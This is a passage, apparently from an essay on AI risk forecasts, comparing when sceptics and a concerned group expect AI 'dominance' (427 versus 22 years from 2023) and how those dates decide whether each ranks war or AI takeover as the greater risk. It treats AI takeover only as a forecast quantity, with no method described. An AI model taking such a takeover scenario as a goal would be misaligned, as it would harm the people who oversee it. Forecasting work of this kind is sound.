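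If the milestone is dominance, the thresholds are about 58 and 236 years. Counting from 2023, the sceptics' median date was 427 years away and the concerned group's was 22 years away. With their own dates, the sceptics would rank war first and the concerned group would rank takeover first, as the popular explanation supposes. Swapping the dates would reverse both rankings.

The concerned group's reversal is more robust than the sceptics', though it assumes that the risk of war stays constant for four centuries. The sceptics' reversal depends on the assumption that they give dominance by 2100 a 2% chance. Their actual estimate is unpublished, and if it were above about 5%, their *q* would be so low that they would still rank war first with dominance only 22 years away.
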